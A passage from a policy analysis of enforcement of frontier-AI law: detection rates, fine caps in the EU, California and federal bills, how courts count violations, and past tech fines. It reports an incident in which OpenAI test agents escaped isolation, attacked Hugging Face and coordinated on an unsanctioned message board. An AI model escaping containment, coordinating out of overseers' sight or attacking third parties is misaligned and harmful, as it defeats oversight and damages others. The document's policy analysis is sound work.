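All of these figures are probably too high. They come from cartels that the authorities caught, and cartels that never get caught are presumably better at hiding. The duration method also counts a cartel's collapse as detection, although some cartels break up by themselves. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, therefore say that their European estimate applies only to cartels that the authorities detect.

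The cartel rates are annual, which makes them look much lower than the fraud rate. At 13 percent a year, the authorities would catch 57 percent of cartels that lasted six years. At the same rate, a violation that lasts two months has a 2 percent chance of being detected while it is going on. A frontier developer that skips a two-month test, or carries out a prohibited training run over a few months, faces a similarly low chance of detection during the violation. Most of its risk of detection comes afterwards, from the records it keeps and the people who remember.

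For continuing violations, García-Verdugo and colleagues cite a rule that the minimum deterrent fine is the annual gain divided by the annual probability of detection. If that probability is 20 percent, the minimum fine is five times the annual gain, and at the Spanish rate it is more than nine times.

Enforcement can deter violations even when detection rates are low. Davies and Ormosi estimate that detected cartels account for at most one sixth of the harm that cartels could do, but that deterrence removes at least twice as much harm as detection does. Many firms evidently stay out of cartels even though a cartel would probably go undetected for years.

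Violations by frontier developers are easier to detect than fraud or cartels in some ways and harder in others. There are few developers to watch, and thousands of outsiders examine every model they release. But a skipped test leaves only a missing result, whereas fraud leaves false entries in accounts that auditors must check, and a cartel has members who can report it.

### Certainty and severity

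Nagin has reviewed the research on whether offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment or to its severity. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises his work as showing that the certainty of being caught is a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment. Nagin himself says more narrowly that the evidence concerns the chance of apprehension, and that there is little evidence on whether raising the chance of prosecution or conviction has the same effect.

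Studies of severity mostly give little support for harsher penalties. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on gun homicide. Young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less on turning 18, when they became subject to the harsher adult courts. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened offenders with 25 years or more for a third serious conviction, reduced arrests among those with two strikes by about 20 percent. But Nagin reports that the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

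More police, by contrast, consistently reduce crime. In one experiment, roughly doubling patrols at high-crime locations cut calls to the police about crime by 6 to 13 percent. Nagin attributes most of the effect to the presence of officers, which deters people from offending, and little of it to arrests.

This evidence may apply only partly to companies. The severity studies mostly concern prison, where the twentieth year of a sentence may mean little to a person deciding today. A fine keeps its force as it grows, because the second billion dollars costs a company as much as the first until it runs out of money. Companies also have lawyers and accountants to estimate p and S, while a robber may know neither. Severity therefore probably matters more for a frontier developer than Nagin's evidence suggests. Visible policing may also have less effect on corporate offences. When German soldiers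 arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud changed less.

One part of Nagin's explanation does apply to companies. People who are caught face consequences besides the legal penalty, such as losing a job or the approval of friends, and these depend more on being caught than on the sentence. Listed American companies have lost about a quarter of their share value when a fraud came to light. But investors punish fraud partly because they can no longer trust the accounts. A developer caught skipping a safety test might lose much less, particularly if its customers mainly care how good the model is.

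Nagin also points out that certainty deters only if the consequence is unpleasant. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the near-certain prospect of a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment broke out, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that one of the two models involved was unreleased. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage, the attack ran from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

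The victim made the intrusion public a week after the attack ended, before the developer, OpenAI, had established its own part in it. OpenAI was well placed to settle who was responsible because its systems held the agents' records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had plenty of evidence, but an outside regulator could not have seen any of it.

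California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, and calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The case gives some reason for optimism about p, because an intrusion on this scale is hard to hide from a competent victim. But it is a poor guide to violations that cause no immediate harm. When a developer skips a test, nobody outside the company loses anything that day, so there is no victim to report it.

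### The Midas Project's complaint

A February 2026 complaint illustrates the later steps between a violation and a penalty. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the allegation.

Noticing and identification were easy because OpenAI had announced the release itself. Proof is harder, because to show that a developer departed from its own safety framework, an investigator has to interpret the developer's text, decide what it required for the particular model and find out what the company did. Vague wording makes each of these steps harder, so a developer can lower p before any violation by making less precise promises.

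The complainant doesn't control the fourth link either. A private group can publish an allegation, but only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties under SB 53. An attorney general with limited staff may prefer a case with an obvious victim, such as the Hugging Face attack, to a dispute over what a framework means.

### Reports, audits and whistleblowers

SB 53 requires companies to report incidents, which means they must supply the first two links themselves. A company that cares only about profit will comply when reporting costs less than the expected penalty for hiding. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $10 million in bad publicity and remedial work, and the penalty for hiding one is $50 million. If the chance of being found out is 0.1, hiding costs $5 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet. If the chance is 0.3, hiding costs $15 million on average,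 so the developer reports. Self-reporting adds to independent detection but cannot replace it.

Competition authorities address the same problem with leniency programmes, which let a cartel member escape punishment by confessing. According to the review by García-Verdugo and colleagues, these programmes raise the probability of detection, though Ormosi found that cooperation between European and American authorities raised it more. AI regulators could also share findings, since one developer usually sells the same model in many countries.

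Audits help detect violations that have no victim. An auditor with access to test records can see that a promised test is missing, which makes the violation more likely to be noticed and provides much of the proof. But if the developer selects the documents, an audit will mostly find violations that the developer was not trying to hide.

Whistleblowers can expose violations that auditors would miss, because they already know where to look. If 50 employees know about a violation and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. With five employees, it is about 10 percent. A developer therefore has a reason to confine sensitive work to a few people, although this slows the work down. Assuming independence probably makes these estimates too high, since colleagues who hold shares in the company and believe in its purpose may all stay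 silent for the same reasons.

### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed leaving much of detection to private hunters, who collect the fine set by law for each offence they prove. Everyone must carry insurance that pays these fines, so insurers have a reason to watch their clients and charge risky ones more. Even a weak suspicion is valuable, because an insurer can use it to set a premium. Under this system a higher fine also raises p, because it gives hunters a larger reward.

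The website Extinction Bounties applies the idea to AI. Hanson's rule is the harm-based formula, h/p. The site values a life at $10 million and assumes a population of 8.2 billion, so a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction has an expected harm of $82 billion. At a p of 0.33, the fine would be about $250 billion. The site concedes that nobody could impose fines that large, but argues that much smaller ones would deter the people who do the work, because they have other good careers open to them. It suggests fines of $1 million per person, which bounty hunters could claim again for each further period of work, in the extreme case every day.

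However, an employer pursuing a large enough prize could pay its employees' fines, so the company's own calculation still matters. For a secret project with 1,000 employees, the fines would total $30 billion a month, compared with a gain of at least $17 billion for each concealed month in the earlier example with a $1 trillion prize. The break-even probability of a penalty is 0.57, provided that the company and its insurers can pay. That is high compared with detection rates for fraud and cartels, though bounties might attract enough hunters to reach it.

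A bounty hunter who stands to collect millions may fabricate evidence or provoke an offence, and a search for violations may expose trade secrets or dangerous model weights to a rival. A hunter who finds a continuing violation may delay reporting it while the fines grow. The developer could also pay the hunter to keep quiet. If the bribe has to match the bounty, the prospect of paying it still deters the developer, but if the developer breaks the rules anyway, the violation continues and the public doesn't learn of it. Insurance is also difficult because an insurer with only a handful of frontier developers as clients cannot spread a loss of billions over many policies.

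### Why a larger fine cannot stand in for detection

Becker's combination of a low p and a very high fine works only if raising the fine does not lower p. The economist Arun Malik showed that heavier penalties also give offenders a stronger reason to spend money on avoiding detection.

Suppose the chance of a penalty, p, starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.25/(1 + x/10) when a developer spends x million dollars on concealment, so that spending $10 million halves it. The developer chooses x to minimize p × S + x, where S is the sanction in millions of dollars. Without concealment, a $400 million sanction has an expected cost of $100 million. With concealment, the developer spends about $22 million, p falls to about 0.08, and the total expected cost, including the concealment, is about $53 million. The legislature would have to raise the sanction to about $1.2 billion to bring that total back to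 $100 million. Raising the sanction tenfold, to $4 billion, multiplies the total by only about 3.6.

An AI developer could conceal a violation by dividing a training run among several data centres or keeping test results out of writing. A company that fears a huge fine for a dangerous result also has a reason not to run the test that would reveal it, and then its own engineers don't learn of the danger either.

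A larger fine also makes a court less likely to find a violation proved. Becker mentioned juries that refuse to convict when the punishment is severe, and James Andreoni later built this point into the theory of optimal fines. A judge who wants to limit the harm from mistakes should penalise a company only if the probability that it is guilty exceeds C/(C + A), where C is the harm from punishing an innocent company and A is the harm from letting a guilty one go. If the two harms are equal, the judge needs to be more than 50 percent sure. If a much larger fine makes C ten times A, the judge needs to be about 91 percent sure. A case that depends on how a safety framework is interpreted may not meet that standard.

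*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models detection and penalties together for people who can fake information to pass a test, such as loan applicants who overstate their assets. Applicants follow Becker's condition and cheat only when it saves them more than the expected penalty. In the paper's worked example, faking the asset figure costs 0.2 and qualifying honestly costs 0.6, so cheating saves 0.4. An applicant caught cheating loses 2. If 5 percent of cheats are caught, the expected penalty is 0.1 and the applicant cheats, while at 40 percent it is 0.8 and the applicant qualifies honestly. A detection rate of at least 20 percent is enough to deter cheating.

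The paper assumes a maximum penalty, set by the law or by the offender's limited liability. It also counts the harm to honest applicants whom an audit wrongly flags. A lender that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers more detection and milder penalties. The model is about applicants, but a regulator that audits developers' claims about their tests faces a similar choice, and mistakenly fining a developer several billion dollars would do considerable harm.

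In that model the chance of being caught does not depend on how much the applicant fakes. Sen and colleagues assume instead that a company is more likely to be caught the more of a rival's output it copies. They find that, whatever price the rival charges for its model, some finite penalty deters distillation completely. The drawback of complete deterrence is that the original developer no longer faces that competitor and can charge users a monopoly price.

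Whether a frontier developer's worse violations are easier to notice depends on the rule. A training run far above a compute limit needs more chips and electricity than one just above it, so it is easier to notice. Skipping a test entirely may be no easier to notice than running it badly, and in that case a regulator that cannot see the test records gains little from a higher fine.

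## How large the fines in force and under debate can get

A regulator that detects few violations might try to compensate with larger fines, but it can't fine a company more than the law allows. Some legislatures set this limit, called the penalty cap, as a fixed sum per violation, some as an amount for each day a violation lasts, and some as a share of the company's turnover (its total sales).

The last column of the table shows how long a company with OpenAI's revenue would need to take in the amount of each maximum fine. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year, which is about $192 million a day, or $133,000 a minute.

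| Law or bill | Status | Highest fine | Time to earn it at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 7.5 and 23 minutes |
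| US, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | No cap; at least $1 million a day | 7.5 minutes per day |
| US, Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | $1 million per day or per violation (accounts differ) | 7.5 minutes |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, July 2026 | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | 15 minutes and 2.5 hours per day |
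| US, FRONTIER Act, original version | House bill, July 2026 | $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order | 75 minutes per day |

### Laws in force

The European cap is about 2,100 times the Californian one for a company of this size. With p at 0.25, a $2.1 billion fine has an expected value of $525 million, enough to deter a developer that would gain $100 million by skipping the safety test. A single maximum fine under SB 53 has an expected value of $250,000, so the same developer would have to face the maximum fine for more than 400 violations to be deterred.

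Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the Act's rules intentionally or negligently, withholding documents, or refusing access to a model that it wants to evaluate. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The providers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission's power to fine them.

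The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. A proposed successor, RAISE Act 2.0, would add daily fines. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the California and New York laws.

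SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines based on training cost for violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The cap was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, a first fine could have reached $100 million. Because the cap rose with the cost of training, it would have kept pace with the industry better than a fixed sum does.

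### Fines in the federal bills

Congress has not yet set any fines for frontier developers, but several bills would. The oldest in the table, from September 2025, would fine a company at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in a federal testing programme or for deploying a model in breach of the bill. That minimum comes to $365 million a year, about half of one percent of $70 billion. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged the fine high enough to "bite even the sector's largest companies", which now looks doubtful, though a court could go above the minimum.

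Accounts of the June 2026 draft differ on the size of its fines. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a maximum of $1 million per day, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives $1 million per violation. If a developer failed to report a hazard for 100 days, the fine could reach $100 million on the first reading and $1 million on the second.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Its fines would apply only in a narrow group of cases. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An incident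 counts only if it happens outside structured testing. The bill's sponsors were responding to the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack because it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), breaking such an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be criminal. Suppose, as before, that a new model brings in $1 billion a month more than the old one. Defying an order to withdraw it for 30 days would cost $300 million in fines, or $600 million at the AI Kill Switch Act's rate of $20 million a day. The company would come out ahead in either case, even though the government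 would certainly notice. Over a longer breach, however, fines of $10 million a day would pass the European maximum of $2.1 billion after 210 days.

The bills from the end of 2026 depend less on fines. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare a revised FRONTIER Act with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ in how much a developer has to do first:

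- Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
- The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, and it relies on independent organisations for the testing.

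Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, promised "civil penalties for violations" when the sponsors released its outline, but the announcement gives no amounts (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill's liability rule could cost a developer more than the fines in the other bills, because damages rise with the harm. Hashim and colleagues see timing as the bill's biggest problem, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Emergency orders, however, would be available almost immediately.

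Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes their definition, which includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar wrote on 30 November that he and Sanders had a bill ready. Such a ban is harder to enforce with fines than a testing rule, because a company that breaks it could gain superintelligence itself, far more than the few weeks saved by skipping a test.

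None of these bills is close to certain to become law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats will then have majorities in both chambers, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

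A federal law could also reduce the total fine by overriding state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three later bills overrides stronger state laws. Under those bills, a company could face both federal and state penalties for the same conduct.

### Turnover caps and fast growth

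A percentage cap lags behind a company's growth because it is based on the previous year's turnover. Suppose a company sold $20 billion last year and now sells at a rate of $70 billion a year, roughly the growth that news reports describe for OpenAI. Three percent of last year's turnover is $600 million, which the company earned in about eleven days last year and now earns in about three. If revenue has grown by a factor g since the year that sets the cap, a 3 percent cap equals 3/g percent of current revenue, or 0.86 percent in this example, where g is 3.5. With p at 0.25, the expected fine is $150 million, compared with $525 million if the cap were based on current revenue.

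The date of the decision can therefore matter as much as the gravity of the violation. EU competition law uses turnover from the year before the Commission's decision. If the Commission reads the AI Act in the same way, a decision in December 2026 would use turnover from 2025, and a decision a month later would use turnover from 2026. If the company's 2026 sales came to $45 billion, the extra month would raise the cap from $600 million to $1.35 billion. Slow enforcement against a fast-growing company thus raises the maximum fine, which partly offsets the deterrence lost through delay.

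The lag is worst for a company with no sales. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build superintelligent AI, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product. If a company like that released its first model in Europe and broke the rules, its fine would be capped at €15 million, about 0.05% of that valuation. The Californian law has a similar gap, because most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's coverage instead depends on substantial investment in AI research and development, which a company without customers may well have made.

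Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising. If the Commission counts the whole group's turnover, the cap on Google's fine is about $12 billion, about six times the cap for a developer with $70 billion in sales that commits the same violation. This difference has little to do with what either company would gain from the violation.

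### California v. OpenAI

A state can sue an AI developer without using a law on AI, as California Attorney General Rob Bonta did when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In September his office had begun investigating the attack on Hugging Face and had subpoenaed OpenAI. That investigation was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

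The state mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, thereby misleading and endangering the public. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It claims this conduct created a public nuisance and broke the state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), adds that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments.

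OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out. It had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also promised more isolated test environments and stronger controls on agents. The lack of a human order may not help OpenAI much, because the state's argument is about the company's choice to run the test as it did, and California's unfair-competition law does not generally require proof of intent.

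On the day of the filing, Bonta's office said such attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. The office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. In the model's terms, the state has identified the company and brought a case but is still collecting proof.

Under the unfair-competition law, a court can order a company to stop the conduct, return money it took from people, and pay a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, which OpenAI earns in about one second. Disobeying the order carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. The nuisance claim could be worth more. When a court treats a public nuisance as a wrong in itself, it can make the defendant pay to remove the danger, with no fixed limit on the amount. In a case about lead paint in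 Californian homes, a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion in 2014. They settled for $305 million in 2019, after an appeal narrowed the order. It is less clear what a company would have to pay for if the danger came from a test that has already ended.

### How courts count violations

At $2,500 per violation, a $1 billion penalty requires 400,000 violations. The law does not define a violation precisely, so the total can vary by a factor of thousands depending on how the judge counts.

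Courts usually start by counting the people affected. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia salesmen, the California Supreme Court counted the people who heard the false statements rather than the statements themselves. This approach can produce very large counts. In a case against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge found about 275,000 violations of the unfair-competition and false-advertising laws and imposed $1,250 for each, $344 million in all. In 2022 an appeal court reduced the total to $302 million because the state had not proved what sales staff said to doctors in conversation.

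Judges can also choose a unit that keeps the number of violations down. The online shop Overstock advertised misleading price comparisons to everyone who visited its website, but the judge counted violations by the day rather than by the visitor, and the penalty came to about $6.8 million.

The table applies several units to OpenAI, using the maximum of $2,500. The 80 incidents are the ones Bonta alleges. The numbers of agents and messages come from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

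| Unit of counting | Number | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 80 | $200,000 | 1.5 minutes |
| Days, for a practice lasting a year | 365 | $0.9 million | 7 minutes |
| Agents on the unsanctioned message board | 1,200 | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| Messages and files that the agents exchanged | 70,000 | $175 million | 22 hours |
| One percent of Californians, if misled | 390,000 | $975 million | 5 days |

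The larger counts are also harder to justify. A court is unlikely to treat each message between AI agents as a separate business practice, though the messages are evidence of what went wrong. Counting the people reached fits the allegation that OpenAI misled the public, but the state would have to show which statements were misleading and how many Californians they reached. A judge would weigh the seriousness of the conduct, how long it lasted and what the company can afford. If the judge chose $1,250 per violation, as in the Johnson & Johnson case, a $1 billion penalty would require 800,000 violations.

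SB 53 leaves similar room for argument over how to count violations. If a developer promises to run 20 safety tests and skips all of them, a court might find one departure from the safety framework, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or 20 departures, with a maximum of $20 million. Both maximums are far below the $400 million needed in the earlier example.

### Why the law limits fines

In deterrence theory, the right size for a fine depends on the gain from the offence and the chance of a penalty, whereas courts look mainly at the offence itself. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids penalties that are disproportionate to the offence, and Article 101 of the AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine that the Commission imposes under that article.

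The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits "excessive fines". In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Court ruled that this would be excessive, because the money was lawful, he was taking it abroad to repay a lawful debt, and his offence had caused little harm. In 2019 the Court confirmed that the clause also binds the states. It has never decided whether the clause protects companies, but Colorado's Supreme Court ruled the same year that it does.

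A developer fined for not filing a safety report could compare itself to Bajakajian, since its offence is also a failure to report and may harm nobody. The government's best reply is that the report exists to reduce a serious risk. In the earlier example, skipping a test caused an expected $500 million of harm, so a fine of about that size would be hard to call grossly disproportional. This argument is weaker if the government can't defend its estimate of the risk.

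Dividing the harm by p, as the economic formula does, is harder to defend in court, because it makes one offender pay more because others escaped. Some judges have accepted the logic. In 2003 Judge Richard Posner, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, upheld punitive damages of $186,000 each for two hotel guests who had been bitten by bedbugs and had received $5,000 each in compensation. He reasoned in part that a wrongdoer caught half the time should pay twice as much when caught. That case concerned damages between private parties, and a court might not extend the argument to a fine of several billion dollars.

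The risk of fining compliant developers by mistake is another reason for a cap. If a regulator does this 1 percent of the time, a compliant developer's expected loss is $10,000 with a $1 million fine and $100 million with a $10 billion fine. The latter is as much as the developer would have gained by skipping the test. Large fines can also lead developers to promise as little as possible in their safety frameworks.

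Many politicians also worry that harsh rules will drive out useful work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that concern about a chilling effect on AI development led the federal government to oppose state regulation of frontier AI. According to WLRN, President Trump wrote in September 2026 that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". For fines, this worry is convincing only where a company might be fined without doing anything wrong or cannot tell what the rule requires. A company that faces a clear order to withdraw a model can avoid the fine by withdrawing it, although the lost sales may still hurt the company and its customers.

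### Arguments for higher caps

Supporters of larger fines can answer the worry about mistakes by proposing better procedure. Under the original FRONTIER Act, a developer could ask for an expedited hearing on an emergency order, where the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. A high cap also does not require high fines, and a legislature could reserve the largest fines for wilful violations, which are less likely to be honest mistakes.

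The constitutional limit may also allow larger fines than the state caps do. In California, courts weigh the defendant's culpability, the relation between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar laws, and the defendant's ability to pay. Culpability and ability to pay favour larger fines on large companies that break the rules deliberately. Federal appeal courts tend to presume that a fine within the range Congress has set is constitutional, so raising a statutory cap also helps the government defend a fine in court. In the case on companies, Colorado's court asked whether each day's fine was proportionate to that day's offence. If other courts did the same, a long violation could lead to a very large total fine without breaching the constitutional limit.

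A fixed cap is hard to defend as proportionate because it weighs most heavily on the smallest companies it covers. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in SB 53, earns $1 million in about 17 hours, while one with $70 billion earns it in less than eight minutes.

For federal crimes, US courts can already generally fine an offender up to twice the gross gain from the offence, or twice the gross loss to others, when that exceeds the ordinary limit. Wilful violations under the original FRONTIER Act would be crimes, so this rule might apply to them unless Congress excluded it. Under the rule, a developer that earned $1 billion by defying an order could be fined up to $2 billion, compared with $300 million in daily fines over a month.

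To use this rule, prosecutors must prove the gain to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. They could probably do this for sales of a model that the company should have withdrawn, but it would be far harder to prove what a two-month lead was worth, because that value depends on a race that nobody has won yet. A fine of twice the gain also exceeds the gain in expectation only if p, the probability of the penalty, is above one half, and detection rates for fraud and cartels suggest a lower figure.

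## Whether record fines changed the conduct of large technology firms

Frontier AI laws are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence on very large fines comes from penalties technology companies have already faced. Most of these penalties concern competition or privacy rather than safety, but several of the companies, including Google, Anthropic and Meta (called Facebook until 2021), also build advanced AI models.

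### The largest penalties so far

The table compares the main penalties with each company's revenue and net profit in the year before the penalty. Because Anthropic was growing so fast, the table instead uses its annual rate of revenue in August 2025, about $5 billion. The FTC is the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of revenue | Share of profit | Outcome |
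|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Google shopping results, 2017 | €2.42 billion ($2.7 billion) | 3% | 14% | Upheld in full |
| EU, Google Android, 2018 | €4.34 billion ($5.1 billion) | 4.6% | 40% | Cut to €4.125 billion |
| EU, Google AdSense, 2019 | €1.49 billion ($1.7 billion) | 1.2% | 6% | Annulled; the Commission appealed |
| FTC, Facebook privacy, 2019 | $5 billion | 9% | 23% | Paid in full |
| Ireland, Meta data transfers, 2023 | €1.2 billion ($1.3 billion) | 1.1% | 6% | Meta appealed |
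| EU, Google advertising technology, 2025 | €2.95 billion ($3.5 billion) | 1% | 3% | Google appealed |
| FTC, Amazon Prime subscriptions, 2025 | $2.5 billion | 0.4% | 4% | $1 billion penalty, $1.5 billion in refunds |
| Authors, Anthropic copyright, 2025 | $1.5 billion | about 30% | No profit | Settled, with payment in instalments |
| EU, Google search and app store, 2026 | €0.89 billion ($1 billion) | 0.2% | 0.8% | Google may appeal |
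| US states, Meta child safety, 2026 | up to $17 billion | 8% | 28% | Settled, with payment over ten years |
| New Mexico, Meta privacy, 2026 | $25 billion | 12% | 41% | Meta says it will appeal |

A one-off tax charge of $9.9 billion reduced Alphabet's 2017 profit, which makes the Android fine look heavier relative to profit than it was. Without that charge, the fine would have been about 22 percent of the year's profit.

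European courts have left most of Google's fines standing. Those still in force total €10.38 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine, in 'constructive' talks* (2026). Appeals have removed about €1.7 billion, nearly all of it the AdSense fine, which the EU is trying to restore, according to Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*. Amazon won a proportionally larger reduction in Italy, where court proceedings cut a 2021 fine from about $1.3 billion to $878 million (Fischer, *Big Tech's regulatory reckoning crosses the Atlantic*, 2026).

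The $25 billion judgment is the least secure figure in the table. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta and its leaders had made 26 misleading statements about privacy and other Facebook policies. It counted more than 43 million violations by multiplying the statements by the number of residents who might have seen them. At the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty could have reached $219 billion, but Judge Francis Mathew chose a total of about $570 per violation (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). A law professor told Knauth and Novak Jones (2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*) that the violation count was the most vulnerable point on appeal, because the state did not prove that particular people saw the statements.

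If a judge in California's case against OpenAI counted a separate violation for everyone who might have seen a misleading statement, a single statement to the state's 39 million residents would carry a maximum penalty of nearly $98 billion. A judge seems unlikely to count this way, since the California appeal court in the Johnson & Johnson case reduced the penalty where the state had not proved what people were told.

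Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states will probably cost it less than that figure suggests. The company will pay in annual instalments over ten years, and it says about $5.3 billion is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and pay the same amount between them, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). If Meta pays only the other $11.7 billion, in equal instalments, and discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the settlement costs it about $7 billion in today's money, or 12 percent of a year's profit.

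Investors have mostly taken these penalties calmly. Alphabet's shares fell 2.5 percent on the day of the 2017 fine, while the Nasdaq fell 1.6 percent, and hardly moved on the day of the larger Android fine. Facebook's shares rose when news of the $5 billion penalty leaked, as MIT Technology Review pointed out. Meta's shares traded 2 percent higher after the New Mexico ruling, according to AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.

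A company's share price can rise on news of a fine that still hurts the company, because prices respond to the difference between the news and what investors expected. Three months before the leak, Facebook had told investors that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion. In the New Mexico case, $25 billion was about 1.4 percent of Meta's market value of $1.8 trillion, and investors could reasonably expect an appeal court to reduce the amount.

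### Google's search results in Europe

Before 2017, Google showed its own shopping service prominently at the top of its search results, often with pictures. Competing price-comparison sites appeared as ordinary text links, and Google's algorithms could push them far down the page. The European Commission fined the company and gave it 90 days to treat rivals equally or face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of Alphabet's average daily turnover.

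Google changed its search results page after the European Commission's order. It made its European shopping service a separate business that had to bid against rivals for places in the box at the top of the page. The rivals complained that they handed much of their profit to Google in these auctions, but the Commission never fined Google for breaking the order.

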